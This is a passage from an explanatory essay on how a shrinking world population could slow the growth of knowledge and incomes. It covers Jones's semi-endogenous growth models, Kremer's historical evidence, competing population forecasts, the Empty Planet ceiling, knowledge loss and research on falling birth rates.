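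Jones acknowledges that the calculation is rough. Subtracting the contributions of education, employment and better allocation from 2 percent growth leaves 1 percentage point for new ideas. Jones then assumes that γ is a third and that the labour force grows by 1 percent a year, which attributes a third of that point to population growth and the other two-thirds to the rising share of workers in research. The 0.3 percent therefore depends mostly on the assumed value of γ, which growth data alone cannot confirm.

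Those assumptions imply that the share of workers in research grew by 2 percent a year. This roughly matches Jones (2002), who found that the American share tripled between 1950 and 1993, or grew by about 2.6 percent a year. But official figures leave out a lot of innovative work, such as starting a new kind of business. If people did more of this uncounted research in the past, the true share rose more slowly and γ is higher. TFP also leaves out part of what new ideas add, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats investment in research and software like investment in machine tools and subtracts its contribution.

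Fernald and Jones made a similar calculation earlier for output per hour between 1950 and 2007. Ideas contributed 1.6 percent a year while research effort grew by 4.2 percent, giving a γ of 0.38. They attributed 1.2 points of growth to the rising share of workers in research, compared with 0.7 in the later calculation, but only 0.4 points to population. The two results for population are close because both calculations multiply population growth of about 1 percent by a γ of just over a third. In both calculations, most past growth came from temporary sources, but both use the same model, so the second is not independent evidence.

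### How strong the link is

Jones notes that economists have done little to measure γ directly, and the few estimates are much higher than a third. Arkolakis, Lee and Peters used European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920 to estimate that γ is between 0.7 and 1.3. Peters used the resettlement of East Germans in West Germany after the Second World War and estimated it at 0.89. If γ were 0.9, population growth of 1 percent a year would sustain income growth of 0.9 percent, three times Jones's figure.

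There are two reasons to doubt that γ is so high. First, if it were, population growth would explain almost all of the 1 point a year that Jones attributes to new ideas, leaving almost nothing for the tripling of the share of workers in research. Second, the migration studies compare regions, and part of a region's gain may come from attracting people and firms that would otherwise have made another region richer. Such gains cancel out for the world as a whole. A value of a third seems more likely, but economists do not know γ well enough to rule out long-run growth two or three times as fast as Jones suggests.

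Direct estimates of β vary even more. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier studies of how the output of new ideas depends on the existing stock, and their results imply values of β from just under 1 to about −0.4. If β were negative, ideas would get easier to find and even a constant number of researchers would produce accelerating growth, which has not happened. Some of the lowest values come from Porter and Stern, who counted patents instead of measuring productivity, so their results have the same limits as those of Fort and colleagues.

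Many of these studies also compare countries, which is a poor way to test either model because ideas cross borders. *New results and a model of scale effects on growth* compares 19 OECD countries with 26 emerging economies. Emerging economies with larger-scale research grew faster, but the OECD countries showed no such relationship. Poorer countries may need researchers to adopt foreign technology, which would produce this pattern even if their research added nothing to the world's stock of ideas.

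A larger population also has to share the same land and minerals, which could cancel the benefit of additional ideas. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, model both effects together and conclude that a slightly larger population would probably raise income per person in the long run.

### Population and technology since prehistory

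The longest test of the link, Kremer's (1993) *Population Growth and Technological Change*, covers a million years. It combines the assumption that more people have more ideas with the economist Thomas Malthus's view that technology limits how many people can survive. For most of history, better technology would then have led to a larger population instead of higher incomes, and the larger population would have improved technology faster. In the simplest version of the model, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size.

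The historical estimates fit this quite well. World population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.04 percent a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.07 percent a year from then until 1600. By the 1960s it was growing by 2 percent a year. On average, growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people. The early figures are little better than guesses, but growth clearly sped up over the long run.

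Population might still have grown faster for other reasons, so Kremer also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If population density was about the same across regions at first, larger regions started with more people and should have advanced faster.

| Region | Land area (million square km) | People per square km around 1500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
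| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

By 1500, these regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars. Australians had boomerangs and polished stone tools, while Tasmanians had neither and had even lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island nearby, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, the four larger regions would have had a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in this order.

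That is suggestive, but four regions is a small sample, and larger regions also have more varied climates and more wild species to domesticate. The model also gets details wrong. When Kremer fitted it to the population density of the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the actual figure.

Kremer's evidence is also stronger for the existence of a link than for any particular value of β. Population growth is proportional to population only if λ − β × (land's share of output) is about 1. Kremer's statistical estimates of this quantity range from 0.9 to 1.4. If λ were 1, β were 3 and land's share were a third, a share Kremer considers generous, the quantity would be zero and population growth would never have accelerated. If land's share were a tenth, the quantity would be 0.7, which is closer to the historical record. Either land's share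 was below a third, or ideas got harder to find more slowly before modern times. The second possibility is another reason not to project today's β thousands of years ahead.

In one calculation, Kremer obtained a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6 by assuming that modern productivity growth of 2 percent a year came entirely from population growth of 1 percent. This implies a γ of about 2, six times the value Jones uses. Jones's value is lower because he attributes most modern growth to education, the rising share of researchers and other temporary sources.

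In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated the historical relationship and concluded, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth has slowed since the 1960s. Kremer attributes this to people having more surviving children as they escape poverty, but fewer once incomes rise beyond a certain level. Better technology therefore no longer leads to the growing population that semi-endogenous models require for exponential growth.

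## How far world population is expected to fall

World population will probably stop growing this century. How far it falls afterwards depends mostly on how many children people have. A difference of a few tenths of a child per woman changes the population fairly little by 2100, but over two or three centuries it can determine whether there are billions of people or a few hundred million.

### How a projection works

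Demographers project populations with the cohort-component method. They start with the number of women and men in each age group and work forward in steps of one or five years. At each step, death rates determine how many people in each group survive into the next. Demographers then multiply the number of women of each childbearing age by the birth rate for that age to get the number of babies. For a single country they also add migrants, but migration cancels out for the world as a whole.

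The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she went through her childbearing years at the current year's birth rates. Replacement fertility is about 2.1 rather than 2 because women give birth to slightly more boys than girls, and some girls die before they can have children. It is higher where more children die young.

A population can keep growing for decades after fertility drops below replacement, an effect demographers call momentum. Suppose everyone lives to 90 and has children at about 30. Suppose also that past growth has left 3 billion people under 30, 2 billion aged 30 to 59 and 1 billion aged 60 to 89, and that fertility from now on is 10 percent below replacement, or about 1.9 births per woman.

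| Years from now | Under 30 (billions) | 30–59 | 60–89 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| 60 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 8.1 |
| 90 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| 120 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.6 |

In the first thirty years, the 3 billion young people have only 2.7 billion children. The total still grows by 1.7 billion, because the oldest generation is small and only 1 billion people die. The decline starts once the large generations reach old age.

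The real world is early in this process. According to the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), today's young age structure accounts for 79 percent of expected population growth through 2054, or about 1.4 billion people. The number of women aged 15 to 49 will peak in the late 2050s, about 25 years before the total population. In the example, too, the middle group peaks thirty years before the total. Most researchers are of working age, so the pool of potential researchers may start shrinking well before the population does.

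### Forecasts for this century

The UN Population Division expects world population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. These projections are from the 2024 edition, which was still the latest as of October 2026.

UN forecasts of world population have been coming down. The 2019 edition projected that the population would reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and still be growing, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). The 2022 edition projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086.

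Two other forecasts are close to the UN's. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092. That total may have changed a little, because the Bureau revised its projections for 21 countries in November 2026, including Indonesia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the United States (Newsroom America, *Census Bureau Releases New Population Estimates and Projections Through 2100*, 2026). The research institute IIASA, which makes projections with the Wittgenstein Centre in Austria, expects a peak around 2080. The central scenario in IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) has a population of about 10 billion in 2100.

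The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington expects a much earlier peak. *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories* (Vollset, Goren and colleagues, 2020) forecasts that population will peak at 9.7 billion in 2064 and fall to 8.8 billion in 2100 (range 6.8 to 11.8 billion). The central figure for 2100 was 2.1 billion below the UN's at the time. The paper attributes a third of the gap to a faster fall in sub-Saharan African fertility, and the rest to lower fertility in countries below replacement level, especially China and India.

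African women still have 4.1 children on average, according to PRB's *Beyond the Headlines*. The UN expects this to fall below 3 by 2050 and approach 2 by the end of the century. IHME expects better education and access to contraception to bring it down sooner. In its data, these two factors account for 80 percent of the variation in how many children women have over their lives, though this correlation does not prove causation.

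The disagreement about countries below replacement is harder to settle. The UN model that IHME criticised predicted that fertility in these countries would rise or fall to about 1.75. UN demographers had estimated how much fertility recovers from countries where it had recovered, leaving out Thailand, South Korea, Canada and Greece, where it had not. A model built that way will predict recoveries almost regardless of how common they are. The Wittgenstein Centre also assumed convergence to 1.75, but not until 2200. More recently, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde made a similar criticism of the UN, using South Korea as an example. AEI, an American think tank, quotes him as saying that the assumed rebound "does not make a lot of sense".

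It is reasonable to expect some rebound in yearly fertility rates, though, because they fall when women postpone having children. Suppose every woman has two children, but the average age at which women give birth rises by one year over a decade. Some births then fall after the end of the decade, and the yearly rate drops to about 1.8. It returns to 2 when the postponement stops, even though no woman has changed how many children she has. Vollset and colleagues found that between 1965 and 2017, the yearly rate in below-replacement countries rose 29 percent of the time, while lifetime fertility rose only 14 percent. IHME forecasts lifetime fertility because it is steadier.

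The lowest recent forecast comes from Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. They think humanity probably dropped below replacement in 2026, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They fitted a model to 236 countries and found that 219 had downward fertility trends of their own, none of which was levelling off. *新研究* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet Red Star News (红星新闻), reports that they estimate world fertility at about 2.2 or lower, close to the UN's 2.3 for 2024. This is below replacement because child mortality in poorer countries raises the worldwide replacement level above 2.1. Fernández-Villaverde also thinks UN estimates of current fertility are too high in many places, according to the Pennsylvania Gazette's *Demographic Winter Is Coming*.

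| Forecaster | Peak | Population in 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U.S. Census Bureau | 10.6 billion in 2092 | Slightly below the peak |
| UN Population Division | 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s | 10.2 billion |
| IIASA | Just over 10 billion around 2080 | About 10 billion |
| Vollset and colleagues | 9.7 billion in 2064 | 8.8 billion |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | 9 billion in 2056 | Below 9 billion |

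The UN's forecast probably puts the population peak somewhat too high and too late. Since 2019 the UN has lowered its forecast for 2100 by 0.7 billion, which closes about a third of the gap with IHME's forecast. But assuming that today's steep declines in fertility will continue for another thirty years could put the peak too low and too early, especially in countries where fertility has fallen partly because people are postponing having children.

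### From births per woman to rates of decline

If fertility stays constant and death rates are low, each generation is F/2.1 times as large as the one before, where F is the number of births per woman. With 30 years between generations, population eventually changes each year by:

growth rate = ln(F / 2.1) / 30

With 1.5 births per woman, each generation is 71 percent as large as the last, so the population shrinks by about 1.1 percent a year. Ten billion people would become 7.1 billion after 30 years, 5.1 billion after 60, and 1 billion after about 200.

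| Births per woman | Roughly as in | Yearly change | Years to halve | Years from 10 billion to 1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 | Mexico, 2023 | −0.5% | 135 | 450 |
| 1.66 | United States, 2020 | −0.8% | 88 | 290 |
| 1.5 | Europe, 2023 | −1.1% | 62 | 205 |
| 1.2 | East Asia, 2023 | −1.9% | 37 | 125 |

Even if fertility stopped falling, world population would shrink indefinitely as long as the rate stayed below replacement, as Geruso and Spears point out in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026). Longer lives would not prevent this. If people lived to 100 instead of 80, about a quarter more of them would be alive at any time, but each generation would still be smaller than the last. Living longer would slow the decline in the long run only if people also had more children.

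### Beyond 2100

Few demographers project past 2100. In 2004 the UN published a projection to 2300 in which population settled at about 9 billion, but the UN has not updated it since. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) extends the UN's 2022 forecast. In its scenarios, from 2100 onward, each country's fertility moves by 3 percent every five years until it reaches a chosen level, and life expectancy rises to 100. The paper shows what would happen under different assumptions, without giving any scenario a probability.

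If fertility settles at 1.2, world population drops below 1 billion around 2340 and below 500 million about forty years later. At 1.4, it drops below 1 billion around 2370. That is a century later than the formula gives for a decline starting in 2100, because fertility takes decades to reach its final level and people live longer in the meantime. Births fall much sooner than population. At a fertility of 1.2, about 10 million babies a year are born by 2280, compared with 135 million in 2022.

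The population would also be much older. At 1.2 births per woman, the world would eventually have 150 people over 65 for every 100 of working age, three times the ratio in Japan in 2019. So the number of people available to do research would fall further than total population, unless people worked later in life.

About 120 billion people have been born so far. If fertility stays below replacement at the levels Spears and colleagues consider, only about 26 billion more will ever be born. On a chart covering several thousand years, today's population looks like a narrow spike, hence the title of Spears and Geruso's 2025 book on depopulation, *After the Spike*. In an earlier chapter, *With a Whimper*, Spears and Geruso (2023) warned that a very small population could die out from a threat that a larger one would survive.

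Other assumptions lead to much larger populations. In IIASA's central scenario, fertility converges to 1.75 children per woman and the population is 4.2 billion in 2300. Across its four scenarios, the population in 2300 ranges from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. The highest projection is 1.6 times the lowest in 2100 and 16 times the lowest in 2300. Projections this long depend mostly on their fertility assumptions.

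Even if fertility fully recovered to replacement, population would not return to its earlier size. Spears and colleagues find that if fertility starts returning to replacement in 2125, population settles at about 8 billion. If the return starts in 2175 and fertility had fallen very low, it settles at between 2 and 4 billion. In the 2023 working paper version of *Long-term population projections*, if fertility had been heading for 1.66 births per woman, each year of delay makes the final population about 0.7 percent smaller, and a 30-year delay makes it 19 percent smaller. Returning to 10 billion would require fertility above replacement for generations.

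### Whether low fertility would last

No country has reliably recovered from low fertility. Spears and colleagues note that lifetime fertility has dropped below 1.9 in 27 countries among women born since 1950, and it has not returned to 2 in any of them. Yearly rates have recovered slightly more often. IHME's *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100* lists 47 countries and territories where the rate rose after a low point below replacement, but only three got back above replacement.

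This is strong evidence about the next few decades but much weaker about the next few centuries. It covers only about two generations, and the 27 countries went through many of the same social changes at about the same time. Demographers in 1930 could not have predicted the baby boom from the trend before it. Still, many of the likely causes of low fertility seem durable, since education, paid work and other alternatives to having children are unlikely to become less attractive. Wolfgang Lutz and colleagues argued in 2006 that low fertility may also sustain itself as people come to see small families as normal. Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková estimate a 90 percent chance that world fertility will be below replacement in 2300, though nobody can test such a forecast.

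Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect that modern life in general makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Small changes in how many people make either choice can have a large effect on fertility. If a fifth of women have no children, the rest must average more than 2.6 children for the population to replace itself, so most mothers would need to have three.

Governments have tried to raise fertility with payments, parental leave and childcare, mostly with little lasting effect. Singapore's fertility rate was 0.87 births per woman in 2025 despite large incentives (Aris 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). Years of such policies have not brought fertility back to replacement level (Chamie 2026, *Rejecting Demographic Arithmetic*). These policies can appear to work because a new payment persuades some couples to have a child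 sooner. This raises the yearly fertility rate for a few years, but Geruso and Spears find that the number of children women have over their lives may hardly change.

IHME also modelled a future in which governments support parents and meet international targets for education and contraception. In that scenario, world fertility in 2100 was 1.62, compared with 1.59 in its main forecast. Meeting the targets lowers fertility in poor countries, so the small difference understates the effect of supporting parents alone. The results are also weak evidence about the effect of much larger incentives. If a country's population halved, its government might pay parents far more than any government does now, and nobody knows how people would respond.

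### Whether high-fertility groups would take over

Population decline might end without any new policy if some groups keep having many children. People from large families tend to have larger families themselves, whether because of genes, religion or upbringing. High-fertility groups should therefore grow as a share of the population until average fertility rises above replacement. In 2019 Jason Collins and Lionel Page modeled this process and argued that fertility would rise again.

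Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues replied in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022) that children often leave such groups. In their example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average, and 80 percent of those daughters also become high-fertility. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters on average, and a quarter of those daughters become high-fertility. Without the daughters who join from low-fertility families, the high-fertility group would shrink by 4 percent a generation, since 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96. With them, the whole population still eventually shrinks by about 1.3 percent a generation, even though three-quarters of it is high-fertility.

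The example proves that growth is not guaranteed, but the population would grow if slightly more than 81 percent of daughters stayed high-fertility instead of 80 percent. Some real groups also have far more than 1.2 daughters per woman. A group whose women average six children would double every generation even if three in ten of those children left.

The better objection is that fertility is also falling within high-fertility groups. Arenberg and colleagues studied 48 mostly poorer countries, with 60 percent of the world's births, and found declines in all but two. Fertility was also falling in all 16 groups into which they divided Indian women by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a city. In the United States, religious women have more children than others, but lifetime fertility fell by about 20 percent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in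 the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019. Collins and Page's model cannot easily explain such rapid declines, because it assumes that a generation's fertility depends only on its parents' fertility.

These are broad categories, though, and a small, closed community could behave differently. A community of one million that doubled every generation would reach a billion in about 300 years, by which time the rest of the world could have shrunk to less than that. To do this, the community would have to maintain its high fertility and keep most of its children as members for ten generations, even as it became too large to stay isolated. That seems unlikely for any particular group, but only one has to succeed, so a decline lasting a few centuries seems much more plausible than a permanent one.

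## What a shrinking population does to the growth of knowledge

A constant number of researchers can keep adding to knowledge forever, though more and more slowly. But if the number shrinks by a fixed percentage every year, the total amount of research still to come is finite, so the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) called this the Empty Planet result, after a 2019 book on falling population by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. The result holds in both families of growth models, but the ceiling is lower if ideas get harder to find.

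### The Empty Planet result

Suppose research effort falls by 1 percent a year. If this year's research counts as 1 unit, next year's is 0.99, the following year's is about 0.98, and the sum never exceeds 100 however long the decline continues. All future research therefore amounts to what today's researchers would do in a century if their number stayed the same. If effort falls by 0.5 percent a year, the total is 200 years of research at today's level. In general, it is 1/η years, where η (eta) is the yearly rate of decline.

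If the population shrinks by 1 percent a year and a constant share of people do research, half of this research is done in the first 69 years and 90 percent in the first 230. By then the population is a tenth of its present size, so knowledge nearly stops growing long before the population reaches zero.

The ceiling follows from the earlier formula for a constant workforce, with 1/η in place of the number of effort-years. Duplication changes this slightly. A smaller workforce repeats itself less, so effective research falls by only λη a year and its total is 1/(λη). This gives:

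ceiling = A0 × (1 + β × g0 / (λ × η))^(1/β)

Here A0 is today's stock of ideas and g0 its present growth rate. If β is zero and λ is one, as in Romer's model, the growth rate falls in step with the number of researchers, and the formula becomes:

ceiling = A0 × e^(g0/η)

In Jones's example, the stock of ideas now grows by 1 percent a year and the population shrinks by 1 percent a year. With β at zero, ideas and incomes level off at about 2.7 times today's levels. In the semi-endogenous case, they level off at about 1.6 times today's levels with β at 3 and λ at 1, and at about 1.9 times with β at 2 and λ at 3/4, values that also fit the American data. Americans have been making income gains of that size, 60 to 90 percent, about once a generation.

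The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of today's stock of ideas, again starting from growth of 1 percent a year.

| Yearly fall in researchers | β = 3, λ = 1 | β = 2, λ = 3/4 | β = 1, λ = 1 | β = 0, λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 3.1 | 5.3 | 11 | about 22,000 |
| 0.5% | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| 1% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 2% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The dispute about β matters a great deal if the population shrinks very slowly, but hardly at all if it shrinks fast, because so little research would then remain that even easy discoveries would not add up to much.

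Jones writes that the stock of ideas gets halfway to its ceiling in 85 to 133 years in the semi-endogenous case and in about 250 years in Romer's. Those times fit a population that shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, although the paper gives them alongside its example of a 1 percent annual decline. At 1 percent, its formula yields about 49 to 73 years in the semi-endogenous case and about 97 years in Romer's.

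These ceilings are somewhat too low because the number of researchers is still rising. If research effort grew by 1 percent a year for another fifty years and then fell by 1 percent a year, about 230 effort-years would remain instead of 100. With β at 3, the ceiling would be twice today's level instead of 1.6 times.

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar estimate in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, assuming that innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy. The economy doubles about every 24 years, and Hanson supposes that it keeps doing so for 30 years and then shrinks. If it then halves every 60 years, the world will see as much further innovation as 73 more years of growth at the current rate would have brought. The figure is 58 years if the economy halves every 30 years, and 92 if it halves every 120.

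### If the decline stops

In an earlier essay, *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, Hanson concluded that innovation "grinds to a halt" when the economy shrinks. A reader objected that fewer people would still innovate, just more slowly. That is true if the population settles at a lower level, but Hanson is right if it never stops shrinking. Jones also distinguishes a small population from a shrinking one.

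For example, suppose a population of 10 billion shrinks by 1 percent a year for 208 years and then stays at 1.25 billion, one eighth of its original size. The table compares its stock of ideas with those of a constant population and a population that shrinks forever (today = 1, β = 3, λ = 1).

| Years from now | Constant population | Falls to one eighth, then holds | Shrinks for ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
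| 100 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 208 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 10,208 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

The smaller population's knowledge passes the Empty Planet ceiling about a century after the population stops shrinking. Its knowledge has no ceiling, and after 10,000 years at its new size it has about half as much as the population that never shrank. But it takes nearly 1,400 years to double today's stock of ideas, compared with 233 for the constant population. It does better if β is 2 and λ is 3/4, reaching 6.7 times today's level by the end of the period.

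In Jones's models, people come up with ideas while they work, so research never disappears completely. If firms do research only when it is profitable, a small market might not support any. Romer's model has a minimum market size below which firms do no research. *The Effects of Negative Population Growth* (Sasaki and Hoshida, 2017) found that research employment in a shrinking economy falls to zero within a finite time.

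Kuruc gives a reason to doubt that size alone has this effect. A patent is worth less in a smaller market, but so is the ordinary work that a researcher could do instead. In Kuruc's model these two losses cancel out, and the same share of people choose research at any population size. But that comparison is between stable populations. In a shrinking one, people have less reason to invent because their inventions will have fewer buyers each year.

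### The cost of waiting

The calculations so far take the rate of population decline as given. Jones also built a version of his model in which people choose how many children to have, to see whether better policy could avoid the ceiling on knowledge.

Each person in this model divides their time between work and raising children. Parents care about their own descendants but ignore how those descendants' ideas would benefit everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. Jones chose the numbers so that people spend an eighth of their time on children and the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year. A planner who also counted the value of new ideas would want people to spend 46 percent of their time on children. In the long run, the population would then grow by 1.16 percent a year and incomes by 0.43 percent.

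If society waits too long, even the planner's best policy eventually lets the population decline. As the population shrinks, the stock of ideas keeps growing, so one more person's ideas add less and less in proportion to what people already know. Eventually the planner has almost no reason to want more children than parents do. In Jones's calibration, population and incomes grow for ever if society adopts the best policy before TFP growth slows to about 0.1 percent a year. If it acts later, incomes have only another 31 percent to rise by the time the best policy involves a shrinking population.

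People would have plenty of time to act. If TFP growth is 1 percent today and the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, Jones's equations imply that the turning point is about 240 years away, after the population has fallen by 70 percent.

People could still have more children after that point, and progress would speed up again if they did. The trap arises because, by the model's measure of welfare, the benefits no longer justify the sacrifice. That measure is based on what a typical family wants, with the future discounted by 1.1 percent a year, so a benefit 200 years away counts for about a ninth as much as one today. A planner who cared more about distant generations would favour growth for longer.

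The result also depends on γ, the strength of the link between population and income, which Jones sets at 0.375. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than Jones assumes as people get richer, decline can be the best outcome from the start. With a γ of 1, lasting growth becomes possible again. Economists know too little about γ to treat the 0.1 percent threshold as a real deadline.

Jones writes that the results are "not a forecast". They might not hold if high-fertility groups came to dominate the population, if medicine reduced death rates to zero or if artificial intelligence made up for the missing researchers. In *The Child Quantity-Quality Trade-Off and Endogenous R&D in Economic Growth*, Yi and Zhou (2025) use a richer model in which parents choose both how many children to have and how much education to give them. The economy in that model still ends in a phase they call "stagnating".

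### More capital and land per person

A shrinking population inherits buildings and machines from a larger one, and these might compensate for the lack of new ideas. In Sasaki and Hoshida's model, output per person keeps growing even after research has stopped, because capital per person keeps rising. Christiaans obtained a similar result in 2011.

Jones objects that Sasaki and Hoshida assumed capital never wears out. If capital does wear out, the amount per person can rise without limit only if the population shrinks faster than capital depreciates. Capital loses at least 3 to 5 percent of its value a year, while populations shrink by perhaps 1 percent or less.

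Sasaki, Hori and colleagues (2023) partly concede the point in a later paper, *Mankiw-Romer-Weil Model with Declining Population*. They calculate that with 3 percent depreciation and 1 percent technological progress, the population would have to shrink by more than 4 percent a year. Japan's shrank by 0.19 percent a year between 2010 and 2020. They still conclude that incomes can grow for ever at any rate of population decline, but only because they assume that technology keeps improving at a constant rate, which rules out the Empty Planet result from the start.

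Daitoh (2020), in *Rates of Population Decline in Solow and Semi-Endogenous Growth Models*, found that spillovers from accumulated knowledge could lower the threshold rate of population decline to a realistic level. A world with about 0.75 births per woman, slightly below South Korea's recent rate, would shrink by more than 3 percent a year. But Jones asks whether a Robinson Crusoe alone on an Earth full of land and resources would really be enormously rich. If machines cannot fully replace workers, income per person has an upper limit however much capital each worker has.

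Slower declines bring a smaller, one-off gain, because a country with fewer new workers spends less on equipping them. In a textbook growth model with 5 percent depreciation, no technological progress and a third of income going to capital, a population shrinking by 1 percent a year ends up about 12 percent richer per person than a stable one.

More land and minerals per person would help about as little. In *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, Kuruc (2026) measures the importance of natural resources by how much their owners earn. When farmland is scarce enough to threaten starvation, people will pay nearly all they have for food, and most of that money goes to landowners. But over the past fifty years, the owners of natural resources have received only 2.5 to 7.5 percent of world income. Kuruc estimates that if the population were 1 percent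 smaller, having more resources per person would raise incomes by about 0.05 percent. If that held for much larger changes, a fall to one eighth of the original population would raise incomes by 11 percent, whereas in the earlier example the same fall eventually halved the stock of ideas.

Resources could matter more in future, but there is little sign of it so far. Eden and Kuruc (2023) found no trend in resources' share of income over recent decades, even though the world's population had doubled.

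### Lost knowledge

All these ceilings depend on the assumption that knowledge is never lost. Jones notes that if a constant fraction of it disappears each year, a shrinking population would eventually see its living standards fall.

Suppose β is 3, λ is 1, and research effort shrinks by 1 percent a year. Suppose also that 0.1 percent of the stock of ideas disappears each year, and that the stock initially grows by 1 percent a year after this loss. The stock peaks after roughly 145 years, at about 37 percent above today's level, when losses overtake discoveries. It returns to today's level nearly 600 years from now and keeps falling.

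With the same losses, a population that stops shrinking at one eighth of its original size settles about 11 percent above today's level. If 0.3 percent of knowledge disappears each year, it settles about 18 percent below today's level. Whether a small, stable population would keep advancing or slowly regress thus depends on the loss rate, which economists have barely studied. Kuruc tried 0.1 and 0.3 percent and called both plausible, but noted that there is very little evidence.

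The best-known case is Tasmania, where people lost the ability to make bone tools. By Kremer's figures, the island had about 1,300 to 5,200 inhabitants, and they had no writing. A population of ten billion shrinking by 1 percent a year would take around 1,450 years to become that small. Kremer thought such losses were probably unimportant for the world as a whole. Jones adds that living standards in the Empty Planet model never fall, so people may still be able to store what they know.

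Storing knowledge may not be enough, because written instructions are of little use if nobody can follow them. The makers of the first microprocessor needed Federico Faggin even though its architecture was already on paper. A smaller population has fewer specialists and may leave more fields without any. Kuruc suspects that ideas survive better in periods with more economic activity, since people who use an idea keep it available to others. Hanson expects a shrinking economy to patch its complex systems at rising cost or abandon them, instead of rebuilding them as growing economies do. If either is right, the loss rate would rise as the population fell, so a constant rate of 0.1 percent would be too low for a very small population even if it is too high for today's.

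### Cities and older researchers

People could also offset part of the decline by moving to cities. Jones cites a 2015 paper by Song and colleagues, who noted that cities can keep growing while the total population shrinks. If city dwellers produce most new ideas, urbanisation would delay the ceiling.

But the delay would be limited. In an extreme case, half of all people live in cities and only they have ideas. Moving everyone else to a city would double research effort, and a 1 percent yearly population decline would cancel that gain in 69 years. If people moved just fast enough to keep research effort constant for those 69 years, the ceiling would rise from 1.6 to 1.8 times today's level (with β at 3 and λ at 1).

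Ageing works in the other direction, and its extent is also limited. If few people die before 65, about 29 percent of those aged 25 to 65 are under 35 in a population that grows by 1 percent a year, compared with 21 percent in one that shrinks by 1 percent a year. The average age of this group is less than three years higher in the shrinking population. Researchers stop getting older on average once the age structure has settled. If the change made them 10 percent less productive, incomes would end up 55 percent above today's instead of 59 percent. The fall in the number of researchers matters far more. Ageing may also make taxpayers less willing to fund research, because they would have more pensioners to support.

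It is unclear whether older populations innovate less. According to a survey of the evidence by the economics blogger Noah Smith, Maestas, Mullen and Powell found in 2023 that productivity had grown more slowly in American states that aged faster. O'Sullivan's *Two prominent economists talk up population decline* reports that the British economist Adair Turner rejects the idea that older people are less innovative and cites Beethoven and Picasso, though two famous artists are weak evidence about the average chemist. The age at which Nobel laureates did their best work rose over the twentieth century, which supports Turner better and suggests that a shortage of researchers in their twenties does less harm than it once did.

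### What has happened where birth rates fell

The most direct evidence on falling birth rates seems to contradict Jones. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) found that output per working-age adult later grew faster in countries with lower birth rates. They argue that a shortage of young workers pushes firms to invent and adopt labour-saving technology.

The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026) reports that countries with one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 had about 26 percent higher output per working-age adult in 2020. The same difference in birth rates was associated with about 16 percent more growth in total factor productivity over thirty years. For comparison, the world average fell from 3.8 births per 100 people in 1950 to 1.7 in 2025. Countries with lower birth rates also had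 more patents in areas such as automation. Among 722 local labour markets in the United States, those with lower birth rates in 1940 had faster wage growth between 1960 and 2020.

Smith doubts that low birth rates caused this growth. The estimate for countries shrinks as the economists account for more differences between countries, such as education and urbanisation, and in most versions it is no longer statistically significant. The American result could reflect migration. Cities such as Boston and San Francisco had low birth rates in 1940 and later attracted talented people from the rest of the country, which would have raised wages there whatever the birth rates had been.

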